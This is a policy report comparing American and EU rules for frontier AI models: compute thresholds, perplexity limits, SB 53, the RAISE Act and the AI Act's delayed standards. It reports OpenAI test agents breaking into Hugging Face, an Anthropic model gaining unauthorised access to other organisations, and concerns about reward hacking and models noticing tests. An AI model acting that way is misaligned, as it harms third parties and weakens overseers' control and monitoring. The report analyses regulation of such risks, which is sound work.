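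The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thinks most of this amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. But the rule against unreasonable risk went further, because a company that followed its own plan exactly could still have lost in court if the plan was too weak.

Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would have covered a very large model that answered routine questions about parcel deliveries, but not a small one that decided which patients to treat first. Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" (Michigan Public, 2024), and he thought that rules for large models alone could give the public a false sense of security.

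The Etzionis made the same point about setting in 2017. It is convincing for ordinary harms, since bad medical advice does more damage in a hospital than in a short story. It is less convincing for the harms SB 1047 addressed, since someone at home, outside any regulated setting, can ask a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to cover more models, and Newsom's veto did not do that.

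Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but asked a group of experts for advice on regulating models. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended that developers publish more about safety, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used these ideas in Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

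### What California and New York require

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and they amended it in 2026.

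| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
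| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of training computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and who inside the company makes the decisions. The company must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarizes the company's risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report.

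The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad tax advice does not meet this definition, however much money they lose.

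SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in that use. The California Legislature exempted these summaries, and reports of serious incidents, from the state's public records law. Officials may therefore learn of a dangerous model long before the public, which may never find out.

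California and New York let developers choose their own safety measures. California's attorney general can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but no official has to approve the framework first, whereas British officials will have to approve a self-driving car. Companies can therefore change their methods as the technology changes, but they also have a reason to write vague frameworks, since a promise to "assess serious risks" is easier to keep than a promise to stop training if a model passes a named test.

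The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company with the full duties. New York's limit is higher for repeat offenders. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. For most companies, bad publicity and the loss of customers' trust would probably do more harm than the fine.

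### Counting computation

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic that computers perform to train a model. Engineers usually estimate it like this:

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words the model processes. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

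Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This model would be well above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but at only about a third of California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. The formula covers only the main training run, but California also counts later refinement, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A company that builds a new model on top of an old one must include the computation that went into the old one.

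Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test its abilities. Large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. Officials can also check a company's compute figure against its chip purchases and electricity bills, whereas checking a claim about a model's abilities would require expert testers and access to the model.

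The number of training operations is a poor guide to a model's ability, because engineers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same number of operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, competed with the leading American models of the time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's.

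Anthropic gave stronger evidence on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were ahead of every other model, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

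Under SB 53, a single model above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations makes Anthropic a frontier developer, which must have a framework. But Anthropic would not have to publish the law's release report for any Claude model below the threshold, and a company that had never crossed it would have no obligations under the law. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI news site 机器之心. The developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments and for generating training data, but neither law's threshold counts experiments.

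Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient. A lower threshold would cover many of the models that 10<sup>26</sup> misses, but as training methods improve, comparable models would fall below it too. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The legislature would then have to act for any change to take effect.

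### The July 2026 attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

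OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has added since July. If its competitors have the same problem, OpenAI may find it easier to show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but that would not answer the charge that it misled people.

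The reported claims rely on laws much older than modern AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against interference with the rights of a whole community. It began with problems like blocked roads and polluted rivers, and California courts have since applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. A judge will have to decide whether it also covers badly contained AI tests. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, which matters because liability for unforeseeable harm is usually limited.

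SB 53 was in force at the time, but its reporting rules were poorly suited to the attack. A developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any deaths or injuries. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over each of those conditions. The federal order on driverless cars similarly leaves out near misses.

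McCandlish also said that the compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, though he acknowledged that this is hard to confirm because Anthropic cannot see other companies' training figures. A lower threshold would not have been enough, because the definition of a reportable incident would still have required an injury or proof of deception. Legislators could fix that by adding any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems to the definition.

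SB 53 gave nobody the power to approve OpenAI's test or inspect its containment beforehand. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have sued OpenAI under the law afterwards if the company had broken its published framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines would have been small. Criminal hacking laws also help little, because they generally punish people who intend to break in.

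The older laws may turn out to be more powerful. Bonta wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two OpenAI organisations he sued to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each organisation would pay only $200,000. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge counted well over 100,000 misleading communications.

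This partly supports Straub's view that existing law can deal with AI. A law against deceiving the public, unlike a traffic code, doesn't have to be adapted to general models. However, Bonta could sue only after the attack, and a court may take years to decide. Until then, other developers can only guess how well they must isolate an agent before testing it.

### The contest over federal law

AI companies and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from making these rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration found too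 burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

Supporters of a federal override argue that developers cannot sensibly train a different model for each state, and that California should not set policy for the whole country. This argument would be stronger against fifty conflicting laws than it is against the existing two, because New York changed its act largely to match California's. Opponents reply that states acted because Congress did not. An override without a federal law to replace SB 53 would leave large developers with no specific safety duties.

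In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud. If Congress agreed, it might override California's SB 53 but not the kind of law that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has mainly used against OpenAI. California could then still sue after an accident, but it would lose its right to be told about risks beforehand.

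The administration's alternative so far is a voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 on what they called "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord is not law, though a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might be open to a claim of deceiving customers.

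Some members of Congress want developers to get approval before releasing a model. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Anyone who released such a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

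On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential draft of a weaker bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates preferred the main bill already before Congress. A court hearing protects developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, which Anthropic had reason to value after its dispute with the Pentagon. But it is hard to prove that an unreleased model poses an imminent danger, and the model may have done the damage by the time the proof exists. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

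Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats are unlikely to abolish state laws without getting federal duties in return, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act will probably remain the main American rules on general models for at least the first months of 2027.

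### Limiting capability by a score

If training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, legislators might prefer to measure ability directly. Two leading AI companies have recently disagreed about whether a single number could measure it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure called perplexity for the company's models since GPT-3.5, and suggested that developers use it to set common limits. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that they had adequate safeguards for the next step.

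Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model a passage it has not seen in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then calculate the loss:

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model gave to the first token, and *n* is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A better model has a lower perplexity and a lower loss.

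Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has advantages as a test of general ability. Text covers chemistry, law, programming and gossip, so a model that predicts it better has usually learned something about many subjects. Most exams for AI become useless once models get nearly everything right, but prediction can keep improving. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them an early warning. OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). But Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, or explain who would check compliance and what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

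On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued against relying on loss. His main objection is that it does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with a capability index that combines results from many tests. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

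| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned any model with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was clearly more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also differed in capability despite having almost the same loss, scoring 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

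Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss. They could change the last stage of the main training run so that the model predicts text slightly worse, then recover its abilities through reinforcement learning. Customers would not notice, since they pay for a finished assistant, not text prediction. To lower its score on the capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could discover the lie.

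Finally, Kaplan fears that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its users want. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger initial training misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. He also concedes OpenAI's point that models with stronger initial training can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

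A limit on loss would still slow progress somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly since a limit would lead companies to put more effort into everything it didn't restrict.

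Comparing companies would also be difficult. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into tokens and what data it trains on. OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code, so its 0.876 and Anthropic's 0.279 are not on the same scale. A regulator would need one secret set of test passages and one way of scoring them. Even then, a model that designs proteins could be very bad at predicting English and still be dangerous, which was Newsom's point about small, specialised models.

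Kaplan instead proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with the capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with the same kind of access as employees, so they could test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having such evaluators.

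General ability can therefore be measured well enough to rank models, but turning a ranking into a legal threshold is harder. The capability index reflects generality better than loss does, because it combines many kinds of task. However, someone has to choose the tests, replace those that become too easy and decide how much each one counts, and every change could move a model across the legal threshold. A legislature could leave those decisions to a regulator and use computation only to decide which models to test. The computation threshold would then have to be low enough to include efficient models like most of Anthropic's, and the regulator would need staff who could question a developer's results.

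## The EU AI Act and the order of law and engineering standards

Leading AI companies disagree about how to measure a model's ability, so a legislature that wants to limit ability can either pass a law now and leave the tests for later, or wait until engineers agree on tests and then make them compulsory. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before engineers had written the standards that much of it relies on. In July 2026 it postponed the rules for high-risk AI because those standards were still not ready.

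### Law first or standards first

People who want law first argue that a technology is hard to change once it has spread. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. By the time researchers had shown that the lead harmed children's brains, refineries and car engines depended on it, and most countries took decades to phase it out. AI could become just as entrenched. An employer that has let software sort job applications for ten years may have nobody left who can do the work by hand.

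Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, holds a strong form of this view. He thinks developers of powerful AI should have to show that it will stay within certain limits before they release it, and that they should wait if they don't yet know how to show this.

People who want standards to come first argue that early rules turn bad guesses into law. They also object that nobody can test compliance with a vague rule. If a law requires "appropriate" accuracy and no standard explains how to measure it, a company can't tell whether it complies and an inspector can't prove a violation. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has long favoured "soft law" for new technologies, meaning standards, codes and guidelines that experts can revise quickly.

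France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in November 2023, when they tried to keep binding duties on general models out of the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. That September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for a pause in the rules on high-risk AI.

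David Collingridge explained why both sides have a point in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Under what is known as Collingridge's dilemma, people can change a new technology cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it has become expensive to change. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s considered dust from unsealed roads the worst problem with motor cars, so it could hardly have written good rules on exhaust fumes or motorway crashes.

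Collingridge recommended that governments make decisions they can easily reverse and try hard to find out when those decisions are wrong, rather than always acting early or always waiting. For an AI law, this might mean collecting accident reports from the start and letting an agency change the technical details without a new statute.

A related argument is that law lags behind technology, which Marchant and others call the "pacing problem". Engineers can release a new model every few months, while a legislature may need years to pass a statute. Both sides use this argument, either as a reason to start regulating early or as a reason to leave the details to faster bodies. The second conclusion depends on standards bodies being faster than legislatures, but in the case of the AI Act they were not.

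The order also depends on how certain the danger is. Mahler (2022) argued in *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* that governments should prioritize regulating existing narrow AI because catastrophic AGI scenarios were so uncertain. ChatGPT was released the same year, and European legislators soon had to write rules for general models as well.

### What happened with steam boilers

Steam boilers are a useful historical test because engineers, insurers and governments all tried to make them safe. They exploded often in the nineteenth century. By 1848, about 230 explosions on American steamboats had killed more than 2,500 people, according to figures in John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966).

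In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, used federal money to investigate why steamboat boilers exploded, and burst boilers in experiments. Congress then passed a law in 1838 that required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected, but it gave inspectors almost no technical criteria, and the explosions continued. A second law, in 1852, limited steam pressure, required a pressure test every year and created a service of qualified inspectors. Deaths from explosions fell in the following years.

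These laws did not cover factories. On 20 March 1905, an old boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded and shot up through the building, which collapsed and burned. Fifty-eight people died. Another explosion followed at a shoe factory in Lynn in 1906.

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 that left the engineering rules to a new Board of Boiler Rules. Its members were the state's chief boiler inspector and representatives of boiler makers, users, insurers and operators, and its rules had the force of law. Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911, and manufacturers began to worry that each state would demand a different boiler. That year the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a national code, which it published in 1915. Most states later made the code compulsory.

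The code included a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler could safely operate:

pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness × efficiency of the joint) ÷ (radius × safety factor)

Suppose the steel can withstand 55,000 pounds per square inch, the plate is half an inch thick, the riveted joint is 80 percent as strong as solid plate, and the boiler's radius is 30 inches. With a safety factor of 5:

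(55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (30 × 5) ≈ 147 pounds per square inch

This boiler should not burst until the pressure reaches about 733 pounds per square inch, so the rule allows a fifth of that. A manufacturer in any state could do the calculation before cutting the steel, and an inspector could check it with a ruler and a pressure gauge.

For factory boilers, explosions came first, followed by a state law and its board, and then the engineers' national code. This order supports people who want law first, because state laws gave manufacturers a strong reason to agree on one code. But by 1907 engineers already knew a great deal about why boilers burst, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had been inspecting them for 40 years. The failure of the 1838 law supports people who want standards first, since it required inspections without defining a safe boiler.

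### A law on uses, graded by risk

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law on uses. It sorts them by risk:

- The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority ranks people by their behaviour.
- High-risk uses are legal, but companies must meet detailed requirements.
- Some other uses carry only a duty of openness. A chatbot, for instance, must tell people that they are talking to a machine.
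- Most uses, such as spam filters, have no special duties.

AI can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. AI that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

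A company that sells high-risk software for sorting job applications must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep records, let people oversee the system and make it accurate and secure. The company usually checks its own compliance before selling the software, much as American car makers do, and national authorities can inspect it afterwards.

The Commission's proposal contained no special duties for general-purpose models. National governments added some to their version in December 2022, a few days after the release of ChatGPT. The European Parliament wanted stricter duties, while France, Germany and Italy resisted. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, after three days of talks.

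### Cars, weapons and general models under the Act

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. Section B of Annex I lists industries with their own approval systems, such as vehicles and aviation, and the EU must instead add similar requirements to the laws for each industry. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, this is expected to happen "in due course". A maker of driving software will therefore deal mainly with vehicle type approval, which already draws on the UN rules and the engineering standards behind them.

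The amending law also lets EU countries permit real-world tests of such systems if they first set up safeguards. It moved factory machinery into Section B as well, and the AI requirements for it are due to be added to machinery law by August 2028. For machines and vehicles, the EU has come closer to the field-by-field rules that the Etzionis wanted in 2017.

The Act excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member countries, so the exclusion is weak evidence of how dangerous the legislators thought autonomous weapons were. A drone that selects its own targets is outside the Act even if a private company builds it. If the company adapts the same software to find lost hikers, the Act can apply to that version. The Act also covers the civilian uses of a general model sold to both armies and the public.

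Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must prepare technical documents, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish their models openly are exempt from some of these duties. The main duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

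The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes when a model's training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer can contest the label, and the Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require officials to approve a model before release, but the Commission can later restrict or recall one, a power that California doesn't have under SB 53.

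A single company often makes both a general model and the product that contains it. The amending law puts most such products under the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general models, so one authority can examine both. This partly answers the worry that a regulator who looks only at an application may miss a fault in the underlying model. National authorities keep responsibility for some areas that already have specialised supervision.

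### How a standard gets legal effect

The Act states its requirements for high-risk AI in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to work out the technical details. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985 and now uses the method for boilers and other pressure equipment.

The Commission first asks the standards bodies to write a standard that meets the law's requirements. Their committees draft it, and national standards organisations vote on it. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, and the document becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity.

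The Act requires the hiring software to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". A harmonised standard might explain which errors to count, how many applications to test the software on, and how to compare results for men and women. The company could follow the standard and be reasonably sure of complying with the Act. It could use another method, but would have to persuade the authority that the method was good enough.

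A company that sells facial recognition or other biometric AI can assess its own product if it applies the harmonised standards in full. If it doesn't, or if no standard exists, it has to use an outside assessor.

The method has a democratic drawback, because engineers on a committee may end up making political choices, such as how large a gap between ethnic groups is acceptable in a hiring tool. Charities and small firms often can't afford to send people to years of meetings, as large companies can. Standards bodies also usually sell their documents. In March 2024, the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and ordered the Commission to release four that it had kept from the public, three of them on toys.

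### Why the standards were late

In May 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, then moved their target into 2026.

Part of the trouble was that engineers began work on the standards while politicians were still negotiating the law, so they had no final text to work from until 2024. The committees also try to reach consensus, and most of their members are volunteers with other jobs. An important standard often takes three years or more even when the subject is familiar.

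AI was unfamiliar. The committee hoped to reuse international standards, but the best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage its AI, not whether a particular hiring tool is accurate or fair enough to sell. The Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, with which product engineers have little experience. They can calculate the load a lift cable must bear, but no calculation gives the right balance between accepting good applicants and treating groups equally.

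In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed a standard to skip the final vote if it had done well in an earlier one. Some participants complained that the measures bypassed the consensus that was supposed to make the standards legitimate.

Preparations for enforcement were also late. EU countries had to set up authorities to enforce the rules on high-risk AI. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Even if the standards had been ready, many countries might not have been able to enforce the rules.

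### The new dates

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to make the start date of the rules for high-risk AI depend on the availability of standards. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission would have announced when enough standards or other guidance were available. The rules would have applied six months later for the uses in Annex III and twelve months later for the products in Annex I, with final deadlines in case the standards never became available.

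Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates. They reached a deal in May 2026, and the final law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the Annex III rules.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
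| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law gives the "delayed availability of standards" as a main reason for the new dates, along with missing guidance and the slow start of national authorities. It requires the Commission to publish some of that guidance by August and September 2027.

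The postponement will have effects beyond 2027 because a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The extra 16 months let more products become established before the rules apply, which is the danger that people who want law first describe.

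Legislators added two bans to the Act in the same amendment. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual material involving children. The bans also cover a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. What counts as reasonable depends on the system and on current technology, and the measures suggested in the law include filtering training data and blocking certain requests. Legislators did not wait for a harmonised standard before applying the bans. Providers of general tools may dispute which steps are reasonable, but a company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs can tell without a standard that it is breaking the law.

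### The code of practice for general models

The EU's AI Office organised a code of practice for general-purpose models rather than wait for harmonised standards. Work started in September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and published three drafts for comment. They finished the code on 10 July 2025, after their May deadline but three weeks before the duties for these models began.

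The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers of models with systemic risk promise to write a safety framework that covers four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report on its risks and the measures they have taken. They also promise to send a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Unlike California's rule on loss of control, this promise applies even if nobody was hurt.

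Companies can choose whether to sign the code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must find another adequate way to show this. But the code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. According to the amending law, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission can still question a developer that follows the code.

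The code took about ten months, while the standards for high-risk AI remained unfinished three years after the Commission asked for them. This comparison makes the code look somewhat better than it should. The code's safety chapter was for perhaps a dozen companies, whereas the standards had to work for thousands of companies in many fields. The chairs could also settle disagreements by deciding on a text, which CEN and CENELEC committees could not do. The code lets each developer choose many of its own tests and define the level of risk it will accept, which an inspector would find harder to check than the boiler formula.

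The code of practice could start from what developers and researchers knew in 2025 and leave gaps for later versions to fill. AI systems that meet a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, so standards bodies have more reason to settle every detail before they publish.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents about general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models that pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests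 for information*).

By then the Commission had a serious case to examine. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to fix their own problems and warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

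OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office's questions to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November, the Commission also asked both companies how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

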